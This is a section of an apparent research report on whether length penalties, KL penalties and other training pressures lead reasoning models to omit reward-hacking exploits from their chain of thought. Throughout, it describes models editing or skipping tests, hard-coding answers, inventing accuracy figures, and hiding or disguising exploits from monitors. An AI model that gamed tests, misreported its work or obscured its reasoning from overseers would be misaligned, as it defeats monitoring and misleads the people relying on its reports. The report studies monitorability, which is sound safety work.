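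One set of tests by Guan and colleagues fits this pattern, though it involved no length penalty. They gave models tasks that were impossible because information was missing or tools failed. To misbehave, a model only had to claim it had done the work, or fail to mention that it couldn't. They found real cases in which the trace gave no sign of the lie. In their other tests, which included sabotaging code, most of the misses they found seemed to come from wrong labels.

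A change to the tests could also bring the reasoning back. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the third, which then accounted for 85–91% of its exploits. The model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. If an exploit the model uses silently stops earning reward, the model may have to reason its way to another one.

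### Would the penalty cut repetition first?

The main objection to the argument is that a length penalty depends on how many tokens a model writes, not on what they mean. Rollout B's remark that changing the expected value is quicker takes about ten tokens, while a long trace may contain hundreds of tokens of repeated checks. A model could make its traces much shorter by dropping the checks and still admit the exploit in one line.

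A model's reasoning usually contains plenty of repetition that it can drop. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) argues that when a reward doesn't depend on length, nothing discourages a model from adding text that doesn't advance the solution. It proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, training on such a reward leads to overthinking.

Several experiments suggest models cut some kinds of text more than others. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) tracked a model's reasoning on competition maths as its responses got shorter. The share of backtracking, in which the model abandons or revisits a line of thought, fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The shares of verification and of breaking a problem into parts held steady or rose slightly.

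*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that, for a given problem, the longest correct rollout tended to use the word "wait" more often per token than the shortest. A penalty that favours the shortest rollout therefore makes backtracking rarer, even though the reward has no rule against it. By the same logic, the penalty would quickly remove admissions of the exploit only if longer rollouts contained more of them.

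The pressure to remove a single line may also be weak. Arora and Zanette's penalty counts the answer as well as the trace, and answers vary in length for reasons unrelated to exploits. If that variation has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a ten-token admission lowers the reward by only about 0.02 at an α of 0.4, compared with 0.18 for the full reasoning in the worked example. *LEAD* similarly notes that differences in length within a group collapse once a model's responses have settled at similar lengths. The penalty then acts mostly on accidental differences in wording.

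These are good reasons to expect a length penalty to remove repetition first, but they don't show that the model will keep its admission of the exploit. In *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), a length penalty cut responses by about half. Phrases associated with planning fell from 24 to 10.8 per response. The paper describes planning as relatively preserved because backtracking and verification fell further, but planning phrases still fell by about as much as response length. A model's decision to change a test would probably appear in its planning.

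Some admissions also resemble the text that length pressure removes first. In one of Beigi and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that it wasn't sure its trick really counted but would use it anyway. In an example from Guan and colleagues, the model considered tampering with a timer and then remarked that this was arguably cheating. A monitor could learn a lot from either remark, but neither helps the model pass. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* classifies self-reflection and repeated verification as text that contributes nothing to the solution.

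A length penalty that targets the least useful text might be worse for monitoring than one that treats all text alike. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises ordinary length penalties for treating every step as equally valuable, and instead shortens each step according to how much it contributes to solving the problem. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) separates the text before a model's first correct answer from the text after it, and finds the later text safer to cut. Both approaches make sense for accuracy, but they could remove a remark that the solution is a cheat, because the remark doesn't help pass the tests and the model may well make it after settling on the edit.

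The objection is also weaker once an exploit is familiar. A model that has learned to change the test has little need to check its work repeatedly, so its trace may contain little besides the plan and the admission, and the admission would then be a large share of the trace.

Even then, the penalty might not remove it. "Set expected value to 3" and "Edit file, run tests" are about the same length, so a length penalty affects them almost equally, but a monitor can learn what the model did only from the first. Which one the model writes may depend on how it tended to describe its actions before the penalty. This may be part of why *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found more disclosure after training, though its training rewarded correct maths solutions and gave the model no exploit to disclose.

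## Does reasoning stay long and open when nothing penalises its length?

If length pressure stops models from writing down their exploits, a model trained without it should keep describing them. There is a good argument for expecting this, and OpenAI saw it happen in 2025. But the argument assumes that nothing else in training favours reasoning traces that omit the exploit, which is hard to guarantee.

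### Why an unrewarded explanation might survive

On the `median` task, rollouts B and C get the same outcome reward, though only B explains its edit, so training on that reward doesn't favour C over B.

The more common style may even gain ground. Suppose a model writes B 40% of the time, C 10% of the time and a failing rollout the other 50%, so that the average reward is 0.5. In a simplified picture of training, each kind of rollout has its own score, and a higher score makes it more likely. On average, each score changes in proportion to

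probability of the rollout × (its reward − the average reward)

B's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and C's by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. B's lead grows only because the model samples it more often. Once every rollout passes, the advantages are all zero and the mix stops changing. A real network doesn't keep a separate score for each kind of rollout, but the example shows why a model's habits at the start of training could matter so much.

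Early in training, reward can also reinforce a model's written explanation of an exploit. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post on detecting misbehaviour, points out that a language model tends to continue text consistently. If it has just written that a task seems hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them than to attempt an honest fix. When skipping the tests is rewarded, training also reinforces the sentence that led to it. Since models learn to write from human text, the most useful sentences will probably be ones that people can read.

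A commenter on an AI safety forum defends this view by comparing openness with good grammar. An outcome reward doesn't depend on the grammar of the trace either, yet most people aren't surprised when a reasoning model writes grammatical sentences. The model learned to write that way before reinforcement learning, and nothing since has pushed it to stop.

Others in the discussion objected that training supports grammar more than this suggests, because developers train models to write well in their answers and the habit carries over to the trace, which the same weights produce. No part of training rewards an accurate report of why the model did something. Another reply quoted a reasoning trace from an OpenAI model that was full of fragments. The original commenter accepted that pressure for shorter reasoning can destroy grammar, and limited the claim to training without that pressure. On that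 reading, the comparison supports both sides of this report's question, because a habit can last a long time without reward but a fairly weak pressure can end it.

### Vestigial reasoning

Forum writers also use the term "vestigial reasoning", by analogy with vestigial organs, for text that stays in a trace after it is no longer needed. Reinforcement learning makes whatever came before a reward more likely, whether or not it helped.

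The standard example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications under a rule it has to discover, such as approving every Canadian. Early on, the model sometimes writes a paragraph of reasoning about income and then approves a Canadian by luck. The approval earns reward, so training reinforces the paragraph too. Later the model learns to respond to nationality directly. The paragraph no longer affects the decision, but it still appears before nearly every rewarded answer, so training puts no pressure on the model to drop it. When an experimenter made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning first, it gave mostly the same answers and lost only a little accuracy.

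This explains how reasoning could stay long after an exploit becomes familiar. It also means that a reader may learn little about the current decision from long reasoning. A model that once worked out how to edit a test may keep writing out the steps after it no longer needs them. Those steps are still useful to a monitor if the model's reasons haven't changed. But the paragraph about income would mislead anyone trying to find out why the model approved the loan.

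In one case from the loan experiments, outcome reward did favour some traces over others. When the rule was counterintuitive, such as approving only applicants with a negative income, a model that mentioned income usually drew the sensible conclusion and got the answer wrong. Traces without this reasoning earned more reward, so training reinforced them, and the model didn't start stating the rule it was following.

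The same could happen with exploits. Suppose that writing "this is arguably cheating" makes a model abandon the exploit one time in ten, and that its honest attempts at the task always fail. Rollouts with the remark would then earn 0.9 on average, compared with 1 for rollouts without it. Training would slowly remove the remark even though the reward depends on neither its content nor its length. Beigi and colleagues saw acknowledgement become more common with practice, so this effect didn't dominate in their runs, but a plain outcome reward can still affect what a trace contains.

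### The coding agent that stated its exploits

The best evidence that reasoning stays long and open comes from a past training run. Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini during training. The model had to add features to code so that all the unit tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, checked its work for signs of cheating.

The agent found two exploits that spread to nearly every training environment until the researchers fixed the bugs. In one, it called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run, and a bug counted this as success. In the other, it raised a `SkipTest` exception from ordinary code, which made the testing software skip the check.

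Both exploits leave a fixed string in the code, so Baker and colleagues could find them with a text search, without using the trace. They then compared two versions of the monitor by recall, the share of these exploits that each version caught.

| What the monitor read | `exit(0)` | `SkipTest` | Both exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

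The traces raised recall most for `exit(0)`, by 53 percentage points. This is the sort of exploit that should disappear from the reasoning first, because it takes one line, it works on almost any task, and the agent had used it many times. Yet the traces still contained enough for a weaker model to recognise it.

The fuller monitor had slightly lower precision, 77% against 81%. But the text search covered only two exploits, so correctly flagging any other kind of cheating counted as a mistake.

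It also flagged several other kinds of exploit. The agent wrote empty stubs where test coverage was poor, decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and read the test files while its program was running to extract the expected values. In one case it built its own local version of pandas, a widely used data library, to replace the functions that checked its work. In another, it wrote in its trace that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the task by making a `verify` function always return true. These exploits take planning, so the model may have needed to write about them. The two simple exploits are better evidence that a model keeps explaining exploits it could carry out without writing about them.

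A second experiment is closer to the `median` example. Baker and colleagues trained a smaller agent on similar tasks and left the test files editable, although the prompt told the agent not to change them. They counted a rollout as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the originals. The agent soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the code, and the cheating rate rose steadily. This time the monitor read only the trace. By about halfway through training it caught almost all the cheating, and in an example from late in the run the agent still states its plan openly.

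With practice alone, the agent cheated more and wrote about the exploit more openly in its reasoning. The four-step argument predicts the opposite when there is a length penalty. When the researchers added a penalty for traces that the monitor flagged, the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the openness lasted only because nothing in training discouraged it.

How far this generalises is uncertain. Baker and colleagues could measure the monitor's recall only for exploits they already knew how to find, and they say there may be many that neither they nor the monitor noticed. They also say their bug fixes could have favoured exploits that the agent didn't explain. They fixed the bugs that the monitor flagged and left the ones it missed, so an unexplained exploit could go on earning reward. They had found no evidence that this had happened.

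The paper already warned that a penalty on long traces could push more of a model's reasoning into its activations and accidentally make the trace unmonitorable. At the time, it had not found shorter reasoning to be a problem.

### Whether openness grows with training

Baker and colleagues tracked particular exploits. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied more broadly how monitorability changes when a developer trains a model only for correct answers. Earlier studies had reported that monitorability often rises early in training, even though it isn't trained for directly, and then levels off or falls.

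The researchers trained two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 800 steps with a reward for accuracy and correct formatting. The training data covered maths, code, science or instruction following (prompts with constraints a program can check), or a mixture of these. They then ran hint tests and tests for flattery and deliberate underperformance, and had a separate model read the traces.

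Their score, which Guan and colleagues proposed, is

true positive rate × true negative rate

The first term is the share of hint-using cases that the monitor flags, and the second is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of hint-using cases and 10% of the rest scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one model uses hints more often than another.

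Most of the improvement came early. With the full mixture of data, the score rose by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 after that. With maths alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Science data raised it by only 0.06 early on, and made Qwen3-4B's monitorability worse on code and on the underperformance test. Instruction-following data helped most. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of it after 600 steps on everything else, the smaller model's best score rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and Qwen3-4B's from 0.54 to 0.64.

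These results support a weak version of the persistence view. Training for correct answers didn't generally destroy monitorability, and often improved it. But the outcome depended heavily on the data, which it wouldn't if traces just kept the openness they started with. On some kinds of task, performance and monitorability moved in opposite directions.

The reason for the gains also calls for some caution. As the scores rose, the models' responses became less varied, and both traces and answers attended more to the prompt, but the answers did not attend more to the trace. In a hint test the hint is in the prompt, so a model that refers to the prompt more will tend to mention the hint more. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace looks informative but has little effect on the answer. They tested for this by altering the conclusion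 of a trace and seeing whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the models that did well on this test also tended to score well on monitorability, but the relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

### When more room made traces less informative

Xiong and colleagues found that loosening the limit on response length did harm, the opposite of what one would expect if traces stay open when nothing limits their length. They trained the 1.5B model on the same maths problems with three different caps and measured the score in each domain.

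| Cap in training | Maths | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The longest cap gave slightly better task performance and the lowest monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a longer cap encourages rambling, repetitive reasoning, which makes it harder for a monitor to find the important part, while a tighter cap favours concise traces.

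This result comes from one small model trained on one kind of data, and the test involves hints, not exploits that the model learned during training. A cap is also milder than a penalty on every token, because a short admission doesn't reduce the reward as long as the whole rollout fits under the cap. Still, the result is evidence against treating the length of a trace as a measure of its openness.

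*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports on 3B and 7B models trained under several rewards. At both sizes, the longest traces came from the models rewarded for passing the task and satisfying a monitor, and these were the models that had learned to obfuscate. Because a cover story adds length, long traces don't show that a model was free to reason openly.

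The difficulty of the training problems mattered more than the cap. Xiong and colleagues' model averaged 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. They think the model earns reward too rarely on hard problems to settle into consistent patterns of reasoning. This also fits poorly with the persistence view, since we might expect a model that learns little from its reward to keep its original habits.

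### Models that reason at length about reward

Some models write a great deal about how their tasks are graded or overseen, which is information a monitor needs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, calls this reasoning "metagaming" when it goes beyond what the task itself describes. The post reports that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. The o3 results come from a part of training that preceded any safety training.

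A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, uses a simpler setup in which the model chooses a number. The prompt gives the model an instruction, and a separate field hints that an odd number will earn more reward. A model that answers with an odd number is following the hint over the instruction. The post compares an early checkpoint from the capabilities training, a late one and the released version of o3.

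The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two. It ignored the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It followed the hint even when the experimenters wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, and the model had to decode it character by character in its trace. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told in the prompt that using it would be misaligned.

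In one variant, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. The model still sometimes followed the hint, and it argued in its reasoning that the warning was probably a bluff. Capabilities training had made the model write more about reward, even with this warning in the prompt.

Yet these traces are hard to interpret. One of the researchers remarks in the comments that the model repeatedly considers nearly every plausible reading of the situation, including what the developers might want it to think they want. A reader can therefore find support for almost any theory of its motives. The model discusses reward openly and at length, which is good evidence that it is thinking about reward, but the traces are poor evidence of why it chose the odd number.

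### Exploits with a stated reason

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides a broader count. It gives a model a computer with files and tools and sets it jobs such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. Every job has an honest solution, but also shortcuts. Thaman identified exploits from records of the commands each model ran and the files it opened, so the count doesn't depend on what the model wrote. A manual check confirmed 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

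Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but was later trained mainly by imitation, had a rate of 0.6%. Every model exploited more on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

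Models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the runs with an exploit. Most of these rationales read like ordinary planning. One task was to find matching records in a 50 MB log. In a typical trace, the model reasoned that a nearby folder probably contained a precomputed index and that checking it first would be more efficient. The folder belonged to the grader and held the answers. In another task, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. In its trace, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

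In rationales like these, the model doesn't admit to cheating, and some of them might fail a strict test of disclosure. But a monitor can see from them which file the model opened and what it made up, which is usually enough. The rationales may also help explain why the text survives training. If a model treats a shortcut as a sensible way to save effort, its remark about the shortcut is part of its plan, so training has no awkward confession to remove.

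The remaining 28% had no stated rationale, so exploits do go unmentioned in ordinary models. Thaman's figure can't show why, because it is a snapshot of finished models whose developers trained them in different ways, and it doesn't separate models trained with a length penalty from those trained without one.

### What a zero gradient allows

A reward that doesn't distinguish between B and C doesn't protect B, because chance and any other pressures determine the balance between them.

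Chance can favour one style over the other because training uses small groups. Suppose a group contains three rollouts like B and one like C, and one of the B's fails because of an unrelated typing error. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, averaging 0.75. The two successful B's get +0.25 each and the failed one gets −0.75, so the explained style loses 0.25 overall, while the silent style gains 0.25. In another group, the typing error will fall on a C. If both styles fail equally often, these errors cancel out on average, but any one training run can still drift towards one style. Each update also changes what the model samples next, so the effect of chance can persist.

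Other pressures are probably more important, and most runs have some. Most training caps tokens, and the original GRPO algorithm's division by length favours short successful rollouts. The traces of OpenAI's coding agent, which often dropped small words such as "the" and "is", may show a mild effect of such pressure. A forum writer who had expected reasoning to stay wordy without a length penalty guessed that rollouts ran out of room or time, and so lost their reward, often enough to teach the model to trim. If that is right, the pressure made the traces less grammatical but didn't remove the model's admissions of exploiting rewards, though stronger pressure might.

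Vestigial reasoning weakens the case for the optimistic view. If an explanation survives only because nothing removes it, the model can get the reward without it, and even a small penalty per token would favour dropping it. The forum writer who described the loan experiment expected that a length penalty there would eventually remove the reasoning entirely. An explanation that the model needs is less likely to be dropped, because losing it would reduce the reward.

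The models of 2025 may also have needed more written reasoning than their successors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its trace. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does by default. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Astra's model card as describing "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". The overview doesn't explain the change, and length pressure is only one possible cause. In December the UK's AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests.

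*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a November study from OpenAI, suggests some possible causes. It measured how well models solve problems without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, and models with certain architectural changes, could do more without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. A more capable model can carry out more exploits without writing anything down, and if it still explained those exploits in its trace, it would do so only out of habit.

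---

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: I left out the results of "Monitoring Monitorability", although the brief asks for them in full. The researcher's note says the tool refused the paper as "not to be used" and not to be sought at another address. I read that as covering the paper itself, including the OpenAI copy and the ICML abstract supplied here. Only its score appears, as Xiong and colleagues describe it. Earlier sections also draw on the paper, so they may need checking. If you can confirm that it is cleared for use, its three kinds of test, the link between length and monitorability, and the o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max runs belong after the coding-agent study.*

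## Do exploits go unmentioned even without a length penalty?

A developer can't tell how many unmentioned exploits a length penalty causes without an otherwise identical training run that has no penalty. Suppose a model trained with the penalty doesn't mention 60% of its exploits, and a model trained without it doesn't mention 50%. The penalty then accounts for only about ten percentage points of the 60%.

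Thaman's benchmark suggests that the second figure is unlikely to be zero, but it can't separate the possible causes. Those causes are easier to study in experiments where researchers control the training and add no length penalty. In several of these experiments, models still learned to leave out what they were doing. The exploit may have been too simple to need reasoning, another part of training may have kept the trace's wording from changing, or the model may never have written about such things.

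### Exploits too simple to need reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a very small open model from Google, on arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer, and the guess was right 75% of the time. The model earned reward for giving the correct answer, so it could either solve the problem or copy the professor's guess.

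The model learned to copy the professor's hint. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score it would get by always following the hint, and it followed wrong hints more and more often. Yet the share of traces that contained the professor's number stayed low. This test is lenient, because a trace passes if it includes the number, even without saying where it came from.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether the answer depended on the trace at all. They changed the hinted number, either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved. They combined the two measurements into a score:

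(shift from changing the trace − shift from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts)

If changing the trace moves the answer by 0.2 and changing the prompt moves it by 0.6, the score is −0.5. During ordinary training, the score fell further below zero. The model was increasingly taking the answer straight from the prompt, so a monitor reading the trace would increasingly miss what determined the answer.

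A second task was closer to the `median` example. Larger Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, received a buggy program and the tests it had to pass. They could fix the bug or, against the prompt's instructions, write a lookup table that lists the expected answer for each test input. The 4B model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of a hidden set, and it used lookup tables more and more often.

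The model's traces almost never showed the lookup table. In one example, the model repeatedly complains in its trace that the code doesn't handle certain unusual inputs, then proposes a reasonable algorithm. But the program it submitted contains the answers to all eight visible tests. The trace includes nothing false about the table, because it never mentions it, but a reader would think the model had tried to fix the bug.

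The main measure in this experiment counted a trace as open only if it contained lookup-table code, so it would have missed an admission in plain English. But a language model that judged the traces by their meaning found the same pattern. It also found that the traces became less open during training.

The exploit was simple enough for the model to carry out without describing it. That doesn't explain why the description disappeared, since an outcome reward is the same whether or not the trace mentions the exploit. OpenAI's coding agent kept describing its exploit even though it was just one line, `exit(0)`. Some other factor probably determines whether a model stops describing a simple exploit.

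### A trace held to its old wording

One possible cause is the KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version. Developers use it partly to keep the model's writing readable. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, noticed its effect on traces while repeating an Anthropic experiment with open models.

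The prompt described three exploits in a coding environment and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway. In some runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its trace and then submitted an exploit. This happened more often with a high KL penalty.

The same researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this more carefully in June. They trained the open model Olmo-3-32B from three random starting points, with and without the KL penalty, and kept everything else the same. The model could solve fewer than 2% of the problems without exploiting the reward. With the penalty, the trace was consistently less likely to match the submitted code. In a single pair of runs with another open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

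To see how the penalty could do this, it helps to write it as a small reward for each token:

extra reward = −β × ln(*p*_now / *p*_before)

Here *p*_now is the probability the model gives the token, *p*_before is the probability the earlier version gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for a token that has become more likely since the earlier version.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the first sentence of the trace counts as one token and that it discusses either the exploit or the problem. The earlier version of the model opened with the exploit 1% of the time and with the problem 99% of the time, and the model now opens with each half the time. With β at 0.02, the value UK AISI used, the opening about the exploit is penalized by 0.02 × ln(0.5 / 0.01), or about 0.08, and the opening about the problem gets a bonus of about 0.01.

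The model is also penalized for submitting code that differs from what the earlier version would have written, but the exploit earns 4 points for passing the tests, which more than makes up for the penalty. The sentence about the exploit earns nothing extra if the model can produce the exploit without it. Training can therefore keep the new code and restore the old reasoning, so that the reasoning shows an honest attempt at the problem while the code contains an exploit.

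Two other results fit this account. When UK AISI applied the KL penalty only to the code, the mismatch rate roughly halved. In the runs where traces didn't mention the exploit, the traces had stayed closer to the earlier model's wording. The penalty doesn't have to be large, either, since it made up only about 2–3% of the total training loss.

The KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Removing it from the trace left about half of the mismatches, and Qwen had many with no penalty at all. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may have given it a habit of writing earnest ones. In earlier work, Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined a prompt describing the exploits with prior training on documents about them, in a pipeline that set the KL penalty to zero. Olmo-32B still exploited the tests without mentioning it, while a smaller Olmo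 model and two of OpenAI's open models did mention it.

Some exploits may seem to go unmentioned only because the monitor didn't read everything the model wrote. UK AISI found that OpenAI's open models had learned to write two traces, one after the other, and described the exploit in only one of them. A monitor that read only the other trace would have recorded the exploit as unmentioned.

The KL penalty matters here because developers may use it alongside length pressure. According to UK AISI, most open frontier training pipelines, including those for DeepSeek and Kimi models, use a KL penalty or something very similar. Moonshot AI has also trained Kimi models with token budgets. If an exploit were missing from a Kimi model's trace, either the KL penalty or the token budget could be responsible.

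KL and length penalties should leave different evidence, though, because a KL penalty favours the old wording whatever its length, while a length penalty favours less text. Three paragraphs of sincere-looking algebra beside an exploit would suggest a KL penalty more than a length penalty, and the reverse is true of a trace that has shrunk to "Edit file, run tests". With both penalties, a model might write a shortened version of its old, innocent reasoning, which would be harder to attribute to either one.

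### Cues the model never wrote about

Training can't reinforce an explanation that the model never writes. For example, in one version of the loan experiment described earlier, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter chat model for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. This isn't strictly an exploit, because the researchers intended the reward to work that way, but it still tests whether a model writes down a rule it has learned from reward.

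The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 44% of its responses, compared with 43% before training, usually only in a summary of the applicant's details.

Here the model misdescribed the cause of its decision. The researchers showed it two applications that were identical except for nationality. Both applicants were 65 and spent about $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model called the Canadian's deficit too small to be a major concern but treated the American's identical deficit as a serious risk.

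These paragraphs did influence the decision. When the researchers switched the nationality in the prompt but kept the original trace, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The nationality seems to have biased the financial reasoning, which then led to the recommendation. A monitor could therefore have followed every step without detecting the rule.

The model probably didn't learn to state the rule because it never cited nationality in the first place. Chat models learn to avoid openly discriminating in decisions like this, so there were no traces stating the rule for training to reinforce. The researchers also tried rules based on more acceptable attributes, such as education and occupation. The model's habits changed a little more with these rules, but it still stated most of them fairly rarely.

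This cause probably matters less for ordinary coding exploits. Programmers often write about skipped tests and hard-coded answers, so a model trained on their text has learned words to describe them. The cause could matter more for exploits that depend on a subtle cue, such as a phrase that a grader scores highly, or for anything that a model has learned not to discuss.

### Exploits that the prompt forbids

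In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) distinguished between exploits missing from the trace and exploits misdescribed in it. They trained four open models on hard programming problems and graded them with ordinary testing software that had three known loopholes. They used a stricter grader, which didn't affect the reward, to check which passing programs worked.

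Claude Opus 4.8 then read the trace behind each confirmed exploit and labeled the exploit as acknowledged, hidden (the trace reads like an honest attempt), or disguised (the trace gives the exploit a false purpose). Calling a file that falsifies test results an "anti-cheating" measure would count as disguise.

In most runs, the prompt described the loopholes, and the researchers varied what it said about using them. In a separate set of runs, the models had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents earlier in training, and the prompt didn't mention them. The table gives the share of exploits acknowledged in the trace.

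| Model | Prompt asks for exploits | Prompt is neutral | Prompt forbids exploits | Learned from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99% | 98% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98% | 2% | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 0% |

When the exploits were forbidden, the models used them less often but didn't stop using them. The ban changed what three of the four models wrote much more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from acknowledging nearly every exploit to acknowledging none.

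The explanation suggested earlier for remarks like "this is arguably cheating" may also apply here. If a model writes that it is about to break a rule, it may then decide not to, and an honest attempt at problems this hard usually fails. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, and it doesn't explain why the larger Qwen model stopped mentioning exploits under the neutral prompt while the smaller one kept mentioning them.

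When a model left more than a tenth of its exploits unacknowledged, it hid more of them than it disguised, with one exception. When the prompt said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B disguised 61% of its exploits and hid 37%. In multiple-choice questions, this model still identified the tricks as exploits, but when asked about using one in its own solution, it was more likely to say that the trick prevented cheating.

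These labels depend on the judge, but they seem fairly reliable. A person labelled 150 of the traces from one model and agreed with Claude on 93% of them. The person counted 24% of those 150 as hidden or disguised, while Claude counted 30% of the larger set they came from.

Innocent descriptions of exploits also spread from one model to another. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues set up a chain of agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent saw the previous agent's programs that had passed the tests on other problems. The first agent saw programs from a trained Gemma model, most of which ended the test run early with a bare exit command. Later agents placed the command inside normal-looking code and justified it in comments more often and more persuasively.

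These justifications were in the code comments, so they would mislead a monitor that read only the code. They also took extra tokens to write. Nobody trained Gemini during this experiment, and each agent could learn only from the programs in its prompt, so the comments can't have come from a length penalty applied during the experiment.

### Could length limits explain the silence?

None of these studies added a length penalty, but the models may still have been under pressure to write less. A hard length cap can favour shorter rollouts, and a prompt can include instructions to be brief.

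| Study | How the exploit went unmentioned | Length limit in training | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, arithmetic | Absent | 512 tokens | None |
| Jia and colleagues, code repair | Absent | 2,048 tokens | None |
| Jia and colleagues, competition maths | Absent more often as training went on | 10,000 tokens | Weak (0.001) |
| UK AISI | Absent | None reported | Compared with and without |
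| Hu and colleagues, loopholes in the prompt | Mostly absent, sometimes misdescribed | Prompt asks for brief reasoning | None |
| Hu and colleagues, loopholes in documents | Almost always absent when unacknowledged | Prompt asks for brief reasoning | 0.01 |

The arithmetic experiment had the tightest cap, at 512 tokens. A model that writes close to that many tokens will sometimes run out of room, so the cap could have encouraged it to skip the sum and copy the hint. The cap is less likely to have stopped the model from mentioning the hint, because that takes only a few tokens.

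Jia and colleagues also trained other versions of the model with the same cap and reward, and these mentioned the hint much more often. In one of them, only the trace tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. The cap evidently left enough room to mention the hint, but it could still have been one of the reasons the ordinary version mentioned it less.

The model in the code-repair example wasn't short of tokens either. It kept repeating the same complaint about unusual inputs, and could have mentioned the lookup table in place of one repetition. The traces in the loan experiment ran to about 300 tokens, which left plenty of room for a sentence about nationality.

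The competition maths result is the hardest to explain by length pressure. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with no hints and nothing to exploit. Responses could run to 10,000 tokens, with no extra penalty for getting close to the limit. Afterwards, the researchers added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. When the model followed a hint, it was less likely to mention the hint in its traces the longer it had trained.

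Ordinary training on correct answers was apparently enough to reduce disclosure on a kind of problem absent from the model's training. The KL penalty may still have put pressure on the trace, although it was only a twentieth as strong as the one that UK AISI tested. The training algorithm, a form of GRPO, may have done so too, because GRPO can favour short correct responses if the implementation divides by length. The result conflicts with that of Xiong and colleagues, who found that monitorability often rose during this sort of training, but they used different models and data, and a monitorability score instead of a count of mentions.

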